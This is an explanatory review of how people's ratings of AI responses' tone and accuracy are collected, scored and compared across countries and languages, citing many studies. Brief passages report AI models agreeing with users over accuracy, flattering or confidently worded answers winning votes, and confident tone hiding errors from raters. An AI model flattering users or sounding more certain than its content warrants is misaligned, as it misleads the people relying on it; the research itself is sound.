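# Measuring the Subjective Quality of AI Responses Across Cultures, and Whether the Ratings Can Be Combined

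## What is being measured and how ratings become scores

People judge an AI assistant's responses partly by whether they are correct and partly by whether the assistant's manner suits the person reading. Developers and researchers collect large numbers of these judgements by asking people to score a response or pick the better of two. They then combine the judgements into scores that rank AI models or guide their training. Opinions about manner differ from person to person and may also differ between languages, countries and tasks. Anyone who measures these opinions in several countries has to decide whether to combine the ratings into one score, and what that score would mean.

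Suppose someone asks for feedback on a business plan for a café. The plan forecasts more customers than the room can seat and leaves out the cost of staff. Two responses point out both problems and suggest the same corrections, but one praises the idea and raises the problems gently, while the other opens by saying that the café would lose money and gives the reasons. If a researcher asks which response is better, raters can only be judging the manner, because the facts are the same.

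Real pairs are seldom so simple. If the warm response had failed to mention the staff, a vote for it could have come from a rater who missed the omission, or from one who noticed it but valued the encouragement more. "Which is better?" combines a question of fact with a question of taste, and nobody can tell from the vote how the rater weighed them. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) places requests on a range from the purely objective (when was Netflix founded?) to the purely subjective (what should I name my child?). The café plan lies somewhere in between. The paper notes that evaluation methods are much better developed for the objective end.

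Groups can also want opposite things from an assistant's manner, which makes it hard to write feedback on the café that would please them all. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) uses one profile of a group that wants a friendly, relaxed and caring assistant with a bit of humour, and another of a group that wants professional replies without small talk or lecturing.

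### Factual quality, tone, trust and reliance

Factual quality is whether a response is correct and complete, judged against evidence rather than taste. Tone is a response's warmth, formality, directness, confidence, humour and use of emoji.

An AI assistant can be more accurate and still get lower ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one AI model several sets of standing instructions. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another was told to do the reverse, and a baseline was given neither instruction. When repeatedly challenged on a test of truthfulness, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the baseline 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then used the assistants to discuss policy or get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than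 the others, although the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly. The instructions changed both what the assistant said and how it said it, so the low ratings may be a reaction to disagreement rather than bluntness.

Researchers can try to keep facts and tone apart through the questions they ask. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) has separate definitions and grading guides for fluency, tone, local tone and local factual accuracy. Raters used them to score responses from 1 to 5 in 47 language varieties. Their agreement was 0.86 for tone and 0.84 for local facts, where 1 is perfect. That is high for a matter of taste, and the detailed guides probably explain much of it. A rater who follows a guide reports how well the response meets the guide, which may not be what the rater would have liked. Raters judging tone were also asked whether the response was helpful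 and insightful, and a response can hardly be insightful if its content is wrong.

The other route is to choose responses that differ only in what the study measures. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) assembled 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for correctness, factual accuracy and length. Automatic systems trained to predict human preferences picked people's favourite in only 52.7% of these pairs, little better than chance. The systems seem to have learned mainly to spot errors, which helps little when both texts are equally correct.

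*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies of AI-assisted decisions, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is behaviour. In this report, reliance means acting on an AI's answer without checking it. A café owner may distrust the assistant but still copy its budget because she cannot afford an accountant, while another may say he trusts it but check every figure. Whether either habit is good depends on whether the budget is right. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition in which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

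A question about trust cannot replace the other questions, as an experiment with 500 people shows. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that structured information about the risks of using AI for health questions lowered trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. They measured confidence in that decision but did not observe the decision itself. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) did measure reliance, and found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time on average across the languages it tested. Because confident wording is part of tone, a study of tone has reason to record whether people rely on an answer as well as whether they like it.

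### Country, language and culture

Studies that set out to compare cultures usually compare countries or languages instead, which are far easier to record. Researchers know the faults of this practice but continue it. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who share a language but differ in medical customs, beliefs and resources. Language remains the usual stand-in for culture because every message has one, whereas few messages mention the writer's customs, beliefs or resources. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 375 papers on culture and language technology for *CultureMINE* and concluded that the field's datasets depend more on coarse stand-ins than on established frameworks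 from social science.

Countries have a similar problem. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one test for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another for treating Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture". *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) says country can stand for culture only if people differ little within countries and a lot between them. Schools, media and political institutions mostly stop at the border, which gives some reason to expect this pattern, but many borders never followed cultural lines. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. When Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies of cultural values, about 80% of the variation lay within countries.

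Those studies measured values, mostly through questionnaires derived from research on work, so the 80% can't be assumed to hold for preferences about AI. More relevant evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had people in five countries choose between AI responses that expressed different values, and found substantial disagreement within every country. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants agreed with their compatriots least when the scenario was set in their own country. A country average can still be useful to someone who sells or regulates a product there. But it describes a group, meaning raters who share a recorded trait such as country, language or age band, and a group only roughly represents a culture.

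### Rating scales and pairwise comparisons

On a rating scale, a rater gives each response a number, for instance from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses and says which is better, or that they tie.

Ratings show how good or bad a rater considers each response. If a rater gives the warm response a 2 and the blunt one a 1, we know that the rater considers both poor, which a vote for the warm response would not show. But people use the numbers differently. One rater gives a 5 to anything acceptable and another never gives a 5, and such habits, called response styles, can differ between countries. Comparisons avoid this problem because raters don't have to choose a number. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public website they built where visitors vote between two anonymous AI models. They chose comparisons because it was difficult to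 set a consistent grading standard for so many users.

Two experiments compared the methods using expert raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating them and by comparing them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on ratings (0.697), and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities. Comparisons were laborious, since 50 paintings make 1,225 possible pairs and each expert judged 612 of them on each quality. They also ranked the paintings without showing how good each one was, so Zhao and colleagues used the ratings on which experts agreed to place the ranking on the 1–5 scale.

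In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared documents directly, they preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against a list of criteria, the better one scored higher 54.2% of the time. A typical comparison took under two minutes, while scoring took nearly five. But the better documents were usually longer. In a follow-up that reversed the lengths, Yang and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. This does not prove that the lawyers were fooled, since a longer legal analysis may well be a better one, but quick comparisons may reward what is easy to see. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive, wordy or flattering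 answers swayed AI judges more in comparisons than in absolute scoring.

Comparisons therefore seem better for ordering responses, but ratings are needed to learn whether any of the responses is good enough. Comparisons remove differences in how people use numbers, but not differences in what people mean by "better".

### From votes to scores

With two responses, the share of votes is the whole result. With a hundred AI models, most people never see most pairs, and something has to join the votes up. Leaderboards commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor one score. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

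P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where P is the probability that a rater prefers A, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A computer tries out scores for all the competitors at once and keeps those that make the recorded votes most probable.

Suppose 100 people compare the café responses and 64 choose the warm one. The odds in its favour are 64 to 36, or 1.78. The gap a − b is the natural logarithm of these odds, 0.575. Putting this gap back into the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.575)) = 0.64, the share who chose the warm response.

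Leaderboards convert these small scores into larger numbers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes the conversion used in a study of Compar:IA, a French government website where people vote between AI models. The conversion multiplies each score by 400, divides it by the natural logarithm of 10 and adds 1,000. A gap of 400 points then means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. The café gap of 0.575 becomes 100 points, so a 100-point lead means an expected 64% of the votes.

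Only the differences between scores have meaning, because adding 500 points to every competitor would leave all the predictions unchanged. The average of 1,000 is a convention. Voters prefer a model with 1,100 points to the average of its rivals, but those rivals may all be bad. Some sites let voters say when both responses are bad. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tenth of the accepted votes in the first round were for "both are bad", but the scoring treated these as ties, with half a win for each side.

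The model also assumes that a single scale can represent everyone's preferences. Suppose the blunt response beats a third, vague response by 70 votes to 30. The formula then predicts that the warm response will get 81% of the votes against the vague one. If it actually got 55%, no set of three scores would fit all the votes, and the fitted scores would be a compromise between the three results.

Zilinskas and colleagues say that rankings based on votes measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy. The platform's own account, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that longer, more confident or more emoji-filled answers may win when the information is equally good, and that this effect is hard to separate from genuine preference. In RSI Arena, a 21-point lead shrank to one point after style adjustment, which estimates the scores with features such as length and bold text held equal.

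### Four questions about a combined score

Whether ratings of tone can be combined across countries depends on four questions, each of which has to be answered separately.

Ratings may not measure the same thing everywhere. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) asked people in ten countries to rate how humanlike an AI seemed on a five-point scale. The average was 3.98 in a cluster that included Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, and 3.29 in one made up of the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. With 1,100 participants, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People in the first cluster may have seen the AI as more humanlike, or they may be more inclined to choose high numbers.

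Differences between countries' scores may be noise. If the warm response wins 64 of 100 votes, the usual margin of error puts its true lead anywhere between roughly 30 and 175 points. Two countries with 100 votes each could therefore have measured leads at opposite ends of that range even if their tastes were identical.

A combined score may not represent everyone whose ratings went into it. If 90% of raters in one country and 38% in another prefer the warm response to the blunt one, and each country has the same number of raters, the warm response gets 64% of the votes and a 100-point lead, even though most raters in the second country prefer the blunt one. The score would be the same if 64% of raters in each country preferred the warm response. How much people lose when they all get the winning response depends on how strongly they feel, which votes do not record. Theorists call one measure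 of this loss "distortion".

The combined score depends on how much weight each country gets. If the first country supplies three quarters of the votes, the warm response leads by about 210 points. If it supplies one quarter, the lead is 7 points, and at one fifth the blunt response wins, even though the raters' preferences are the same in every case. A statistician can weight countries by population, by number of users or equally, but the ratings provide no basis for choosing among these options.

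## How far tone preferences vary between countries, languages and tasks

The weight given to each country's ratings matters only if people in different countries prefer different tones from an assistant. Researchers have found such differences, but few are large or well established, and people within the same country disagree a great deal. The tone someone prefers also depends on what they are asking for.

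### An experiment with live conversations

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 3,500 people in ten countries talked with a chatbot in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. They then answered questions about the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The first 1,100 participants all used the same version. Their ratings, mentioned earlier, were higher in one set of countries, including India, Egypt and Nigeria, than in another that included the United States and Japan. The gap was a little over half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far individual ratings spread around their average. Based on the published averages and spreads, the set of countries a person came from accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ratings. The rest was variation among people within the same set, much as people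 in five countries disagreed with their compatriots about the values an AI response should express. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly, and ratings rose with age until around 50, then fell.

People can find a chatbot humanlike without liking that, so the researchers also asked what they would prefer. About 76% wanted an AI more humanlike than the one they had just used, but it is less clear what they meant by humanlike. When people explained why the chatbot had seemed human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. These percentages are rough, because an AI model sorted the answers into categories on which two human coders had often disagreed. Still, many people who ask for a more humanlike assistant may want a better conversation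 rather than warmer wording.

The researchers then gave each of another 2,400 people, 400 from each of six countries, one of four versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in design and sociability. The humanlike designs had a person's name and picture, used slang and emoji, and varied the speed and length of their replies, while the machine-like designs had a picture of a robot and answered quickly in a neutral style. The more sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to the facts and the task.

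People rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike when it was high in both humanlike design and sociability than when it was low in both. Humanlike design alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone added 0.18. People also sent more messages when the chatbot was more humanlike, but they did not consider it more intelligent or competent.

The researchers measured trust with questions and a game played for real money. Each participant received 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI, which got three times that number and decided how many to give back. Someone who sent 60 points would keep 40, and the AI would have 180. If the AI gave back 90, the person would finish with 130 points, but if it gave back nothing, they would finish with 40. The researchers told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points.

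Across the six countries, people sent as many points to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one. The samples were large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more, so any overall effect on this kind of trust was small. But the game tests whether people expect the AI to share, which is different from whether they rely on its answers.

Opposite reactions in different countries can average out to zero. In Brazil, humanlike versions made people more likely to say that they trusted the AI, would use it again and could see it as a friend. In Japan, people became less likely to say each of these things when the chatbot combined humanlike design with low sociability. That version used emoji and slang without being especially warm, so Japanese participants may have disliked the mismatch rather than a humanlike manner in general.

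The researchers rightly call their country results exploratory. Only about 100 people per country used each version, enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 0.4 standard deviations. Across all countries, the effect on the number of messages was 0.25 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 within a country would have required about 400 people per version. The researchers also estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of these would look statistically significant by chance even if the versions had no effect. The contrast between Brazil and Japan justifies a larger experiment in both countries, but it is too weak a basis for a developer to choose a tone for either one.

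### Emoji in conversations about mental health

That experiment combined emoji with slang, a name and pauses, so we can't tell which of them people were reacting to. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots in mental Health*, varied the emoji separately. According to a news report on the study, Petrova's (2026) *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*, they showed 394 people in the United States and 401 in China conversations between a person and ChatGPT about anxiety and depression. ChatGPT's replies either contained emoji or were plain text. The person either expressed their feelings or asked practical questions, and the conversation was either a single exchange or a longer one.

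American participants rated the information as worse when replies contained emoji. When the person in the conversation was pouring out their feelings, emoji also made Americans less willing to use such a service themselves. Americans rated longer conversations higher on every measure.

The Chinese participants' ratings stayed the same whatever the researchers changed. Lee and colleagues suggest that Chinese readers may judge a conversation as a whole rather than by small details of style. But many Chinese participants had already chosen the top of the scale, so these unchanged ratings are hard to interpret. Someone who thinks both replies deserve the highest score will give it to both, even if they like one slightly less. Their ratings did not change for longer conversations either, which Americans clearly valued, so the scale may have had too little room to show a preference. A pairwise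 comparison would have avoided this problem.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that emoji can put Americans off a mental-health chatbot, but it does not show what Chinese users think of them. Participants also read someone else's conversation, and a person in distress may react differently to a smiley face in a reply to their own message.

### What people say they want from AI

Surveys have found broader differences in attitudes between East Asians and Westerners. Some of these surveys start from a distinction in cultural psychology between independent and interdependent views of the self. People with an independent view see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to shape them, while people with an interdependent view see themselves as connected to their surroundings and open to their influence. Researchers at Stanford University expected the independent view to be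 more common among European Americans and the interdependent view to be more common among Chinese people, and a survey of 373 people supported this.

Stanford HAI's *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024) describes a survey of 348 people about AI. Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it, though they still wanted some control. European Americans preferred AI with less autonomy, spontaneity and emotion. African Americans wanted control, as European Americans did, but their desire for connection fell between that of the other two groups. An average for the whole United States would have hidden this difference between African Americans and European Americans.

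These answers are only loosely related to tone. Respondents were imagining AI systems that would, for example, manage a home or protect forests from fire. Someone might want to feel connected to an AI that runs the house and still prefer brief, plain replies from a chatbot. The researchers acknowledged that their samples were small and that they had not checked whether people's answers matched how they use AI.

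*East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) reports on two surveys by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, one of 675 university students in Canada and one of 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Participants of East Asian background expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than those of European background did. Among the East Asian students, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy it more than those born there. A study that recorded only country of residence would have missed both differences among the students, since they were all in Canada.

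Folk and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to a greater tendency among East Asians to see human qualities in technology, and their Japanese participants scored higher on this than Americans. Yet in the ten-country experiment, Japan was among the countries where people found the chatbot less humanlike, and humanlike design put some Japanese users off. The experimenters suggest that people used to humanlike machines may expect more of them and notice when they seem insincere. Another possible explanation is that people like the idea of talking to a chatbot but dislike the way a particular one talks. Folk and colleagues asked about technology in general and an imagined conversation, whereas the experiment asked about a chatbot that people had just used.

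Countries can also differ in their general attitude to chatbots while agreeing on what makes one pleasant. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* analysed about a million social media discussions in the United States and China. Chinese users tended to treat conversational agents as a source of enjoyment and wrote about them positively, while Americans saw them more as tools and had mixed feelings. In both countries, people who perceived an agent as warm tended to feel more positive about it. This doesn't prove that warmth made them like the agent, since people may also describe something as warm because they already like it.

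### How much depends on the task

The café owner may want encouragement when she shares her business plan but not when she asks how to register for tax. Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, tested how preferences change with the situation. They presented 51 people with twelve situations, including a promotion, insomnia and the death of a loved one. For each one, participants chose between an unemotional, a moderately emotional and a deeply emotional reply. The researchers kept the three replies similar in length and amount of advice.

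Preferences varied between situations by more than chance would easily explain. People tended to choose deep emotion for a promotion or a dream job, and moderate emotion for regret over past mistakes. But no difference between any two situations remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and 51 people were too few to establish which situations call for which style. The researchers found no clear difference between men and women.

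The design also made an effect of situation easier to detect than an effect of gender. Every participant judged all twelve situations, so the study could compare each person's judgments across situations. To find an effect of gender, it had to compare 25 men with 26 women, who also differed in other ways. A study that compares countries has the same disadvantage, so if it finds that tasks matter and groups don't, this may be part of the reason.

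Even in this small study, people disagreed about how emotional replies should be. When they rated the styles afterwards, moderately and deeply emotional replies had almost the same average, 7.98 and 7.96. The averages alone would suggest that the two styles were interchangeable, but the ratings for deep emotion were much more spread out. Some people loved it and others found it exaggerated or artificial.

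Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, looked at preferences in far larger collections of responses. They invented a measure called HumT, which scores how humanlike a text is. It uses GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable the text would be after "He said" or "She said", and how probable after "It said":

HumT = ln(P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said"))

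where P is a probability and ln is the natural logarithm. "Hello!" gets a positive score, because people say it more often than things do, while a piece of computer code gets a negative one.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples, many of them pairs in which one response had been preferred to the other. On average, the preferred responses were less humanlike. The difference was largest in PRISM, a collection of conversations, many about contentious subjects, with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Preferred responses there were about 4% less humanlike, as measured by the ratio of the two probabilities. Greetings were the exception, with preferred responses 3% more humanlike, but that difference was not statistically significant. In votes from Chatbot Arena, people preferred the less humanlike responses within every topic. The topic clearly affected how humanlike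 the responses were, but the evidence that it reversed people's preference is weak.

The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with AI. They don't list country among these factors, although PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, so the result doesn't show whether countries differ. All the text was in English, and GPT-2's estimates of what a person would say are based mainly on American English.

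The HumT study's finding also seems to contradict the ten-country study, in which 76% of people wanted a more humanlike AI. The two studies probably use "humanlike" differently. HumT gives high scores to personal pronouns and friendly phrases such as "happy to help", while people in the ten countries thought more about how well the conversation flowed. People may want an assistant that understands what they mean and leaves out the pleasantries.

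Some of the preference may be a dislike of padding. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to write in a less humanlike way and had people compare its responses with the original model's on 500 requests. People preferred the new responses for 40% of the requests and the originals for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who preferred the new responses often praised them for being less wordy, while others missed the friendliness of the originals.

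In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the effects of culture and subject matter more directly, though they studied what people said rather than how they said it. They translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. For each summary in each language, three people wrote down the moral of the story, giving 588 morals. The researchers then used software to score how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals for the same story scored 0.42 on average when written in different languages and only 0.011 higher when written in the same language, a difference just short of statistical significance.

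Wu and Piper also showed readers pairs of morals and collected more than 2,100 choices. Readers strongly preferred a moral written for the story they had just read to one written for another story, but only slightly preferred morals by people from their own country and language. The comparison is slightly biased towards finding that the story matters more than culture, because a moral from the wrong story is close to a wrong answer, while one from another country is at worst unfamiliar. The researchers also machine-translated every moral, which may have removed much of its distinctive style. The study suggests that readers in different countries draw similar lessons from a story, but it can't show that they would like those lessons delivered in the same way.

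None of these studies compared the size of the effects that country and task have on tone preferences. The emoji experiment came closest, since it varied the kind of request in two countries. Among Americans, emoji reduced willingness to use the chatbot only when the person in the conversation was talking openly about their feelings. Americans therefore have no single preference about emoji that a researcher could compare with a Chinese one.

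Two countries can appear to differ in their tone preferences only because their people make different kinds of requests. Suppose that in both countries, 70% of people prefer the warm response when they ask about a personal problem, and 40% prefer it when they ask about business. If 80% of requests in the first country are personal and the rest are about business, the warm response wins 64% of the votes there. If only 20% are personal in the second country, it wins 46%. The gap comes entirely from the mix of requests, since people making the same kind of request have the same preferences in both countries.

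### What AI models supply in different languages

AI models' manner varies between languages, so people in different countries may already be getting different treatment. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Claude’s values across models and languages*, an analysis of 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination.

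An AI model checked Claude's responses in each conversation for signs of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy or brevity. Anthropic then defined four contrasts from values that tended to appear together. The languages differed most on the first and fourth contrasts.

| Contrast | Languages at one end | Languages at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (encouragement, affirmation) or rigour (accuracy, asking for evidence) | Warmth: Hindi, Arabic | Rigour: English, Russian |
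| Deference (accommodating the user's wishes) or caution (guarding against harm) | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Depth (nuance, detail) or brevity (doing only what the user asked) | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candour (admitting uncertainty and mistakes) or execution (a polished, confident result) | Candour: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

Speakers of different languages might ask for different things, so Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. In effect, this compares similar conversations, so Hindi responses would not appear warmer just because more Hindi speakers had asked for comfort.

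These differences are averages, and individual conversations varied widely around them. Together, the four contrasts accounted for about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls. Anthropic published clearer figures for models than for languages. Sonnet 4.6, the warmest of the three models, was only 0.17 standard deviations warmer than the average conversation.

The labels may also be biased. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6 assigned them, so one of the models under study was labeling its own responses and those of other Claude models. It might, for example, mistake ordinary politeness in Hindi for warmth. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some bias.

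Even perfect labels would not show whether users liked what Claude wrote, because nobody asked them. Claude's warmth in Hindi might suit Hindi speakers' conversational customs, or it might be an accident of training. Anthropic has much more training text in some languages than in others, and professional writing may make up a larger share of the text in some languages. Anthropic says it does not yet know what causes the differences or how much variation users want.

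The controls make the results an even poorer guide to what people want. If Hindi speakers write warmly and Claude answers in kind, their messages are some evidence of the tone they like. To isolate the effect of language, Anthropic controlled for the values users expressed, which removed much of that evidence and left only the warmth that users' own words don't explain.

In Anthropic's example of why tone differences between languages matter, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. The warmer reply in Hindi has done the Hindi speaker a disservice if she would have preferred a more rigorous assessment, but it may have helped her if she would have taken bluntness as an insult and ignored the advice.

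Differences in what models write also complicate experiments on what people like. In the ten-country study, people talked to GPT-4o in their own languages, and its manner may have varied between languages as Claude's does. Indians who used Hindi and Egyptians who used Arabic might have found the chatbot more humanlike partly because its replies to them were warmer. Language can't explain all of the difference in ratings, because Nigerians and Americans both used English, yet Nigeria was in the group with the higher ratings. But the experiment can't show how much of the rest came from differences between the people and how much from differences in what the chatbot said to them.

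Lee and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote longer replies in Chinese, so for their emoji study they wrote the replies in English and translated them into Chinese. People in both countries therefore read nearly the same content, but the Chinese participants were judging translated English rather than what ChatGPT would have written for them. Matched replies like these are better for finding out whether people's tastes differ, while live replies from the model are better for measuring how satisfied people are with the product they get. To learn what Hindi speakers want from feedback on a business plan, a researcher could ask some of them to write a warm version and a blunt one containing the same corrections, and then ask others which they prefer.

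## Separating factual quality from tone

Most responses that people rate differ in both content and tone. Asking raters to allow for differences in tone doesn't work well, because tone affects whether they notice errors.

### How confident wording hides errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by AI models of the time. One group of people gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they considered important. Another group recorded whether the text contained each of ten kinds of error, such as a false statement, a repetition or a refusal to answer. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and false statements lowered it much less.

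A second experiment suggests that people fail to notice false statements, rather than that they care little about them. Hosking and colleagues told AI models to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Raters again looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses for each kind of error themselves. The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses than for cautious ones.

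The instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% for models without such instructions. Hosking and colleagues excluded the refusals, but the remaining cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in these answers than in ordinary ones, yet the raters thought they had more. This is good evidence that tone misled the raters, although the researchers were not impartial because they were checking responses from their own experiment.

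People also gave higher overall scores to responses they considered more assertive. The correlation was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't measure how much assertive wording raises a score.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar effect. People reading an AI model's step-by-step reasoning were less likely to notice flaws in it when the tone was confident. The effect was strongest for omissions, such as feedback on the café plan that never mentions the missing staff costs. Confident wording hardly changed how much people agreed with the AI or said they trusted it, so a question about trust would not have revealed the problem.

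An AI's stated confidence can also make people surer of themselves without making them more accurate. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared people who saw an AI's answer with people who also saw how confident the AI was. Both groups were about 70% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average confidence was 0.85 among those who saw the AI's confidence and 0.78 among the others.

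Raters may be poor at spotting errors whatever the tone. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine that came with some indication of the AI's confidence. They gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. Individual ratings varied so much that, if they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 55% of the time.

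This matters for comparisons between countries because AI models don't sound equally confident in every language. Claude, for instance, tends to admit uncertainty in Dutch and to give polished, confident answers in Indonesian. Indonesian raters might therefore miss more errors than equally careful Dutch raters, and a researcher could mistake the difference in scores for a difference in taste.

People don't always prefer the advice that helps them most. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people whether 40 claims were true, and offered them advice in eight rhetorical styles. On average, people judged 56% of the claims correctly before the advice and 72% after. The style they liked most added context to the relevant fact, but it did not improve their accuracy by a statistically significant amount. A plain statement of the key evidence produced one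 of the largest improvements but ranked only in the middle for preference. The styles also differed in the information they gave, and some were designed to mislead, so the experiment compares kinds of advice more than tones. Each style appeared with only five claims, which may have been easier or harder than the claims used for other styles.

### Checking the facts first

A researcher can have experts check every response against evidence, then discard the responses with errors and ask raters to judge only the tone of the rest. For the café plan, an accountant could confirm that each response points out both problems and suggests workable corrections. Ordinary raters would then say which response they prefer. The responses can come straight from the AI models people use, so the results apply to real products.

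The checking has to be thorough, because even experts can miss errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers to judge AI-written conditions that a piece of code was supposed to satisfy. They recognised 73.9% of the correct conditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance, and they felt just as confident either way. Cheap raters can be even less reliable. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowdworkers to find errors in summaries, and only 24% of the workers passed a simple attention check. A checker should therefore run the code, redo the sums or look up the source.

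Researchers can test the checkers by giving them some responses with known errors and counting how many they find. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji) used answers with deliberate flaws to study how crowdworkers and experts judge AI responses. A multi-country study needs to test its checkers in every country, because an answer about registering a café for tax that is correct in France may be wrong in Brazil.

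If a study discards incorrect responses, it compares models only on requests that both answered correctly. Suppose a blunt model answers 90 of 100 requests correctly and a warm model answers 60. At most 60 pairs remain. Even if raters prefer the warm model's tone in these pairs, users may still be better off with the blunt model because it makes fewer mistakes. The remaining responses can also differ in detail or clarity, so the study can show which correct responses people prefer, but not that tone is the reason.

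### Rewriting one response in several tones

To test whether tone itself changes people's judgements, a researcher can write the same content in several tones and randomly assign readers to a version. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this with 304 people in the United States in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They had an AI model write an answer in a neutral tone and then add either hedges such as "I'm not sure" or assertive phrases such as "undoubtedly". They also varied how much detail the answers contained. Participants rated on a slider how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading the answer.

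Detailed answers in the neutral tone changed people's beliefs most. Assertive answers also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them change sides. The AI was always right about factual claims, so the experiment doesn't test whether a confident tone hides errors.

Testing whether tone changes how much raters penalize a flaw requires a flawed version in each tone. For the café plan, a researcher could write a warm response and a blunt one, each in two versions, one that mentions the missing staff costs and one that doesn't. If failing to mention them lowers the blunt response's average rating by 1 point but the warm response's by only 0.2, then either warmth stopped raters from noticing the omission, or they noticed and forgave it. Asking raters afterwards whether the response mentioned staff costs would help distinguish these explanations.

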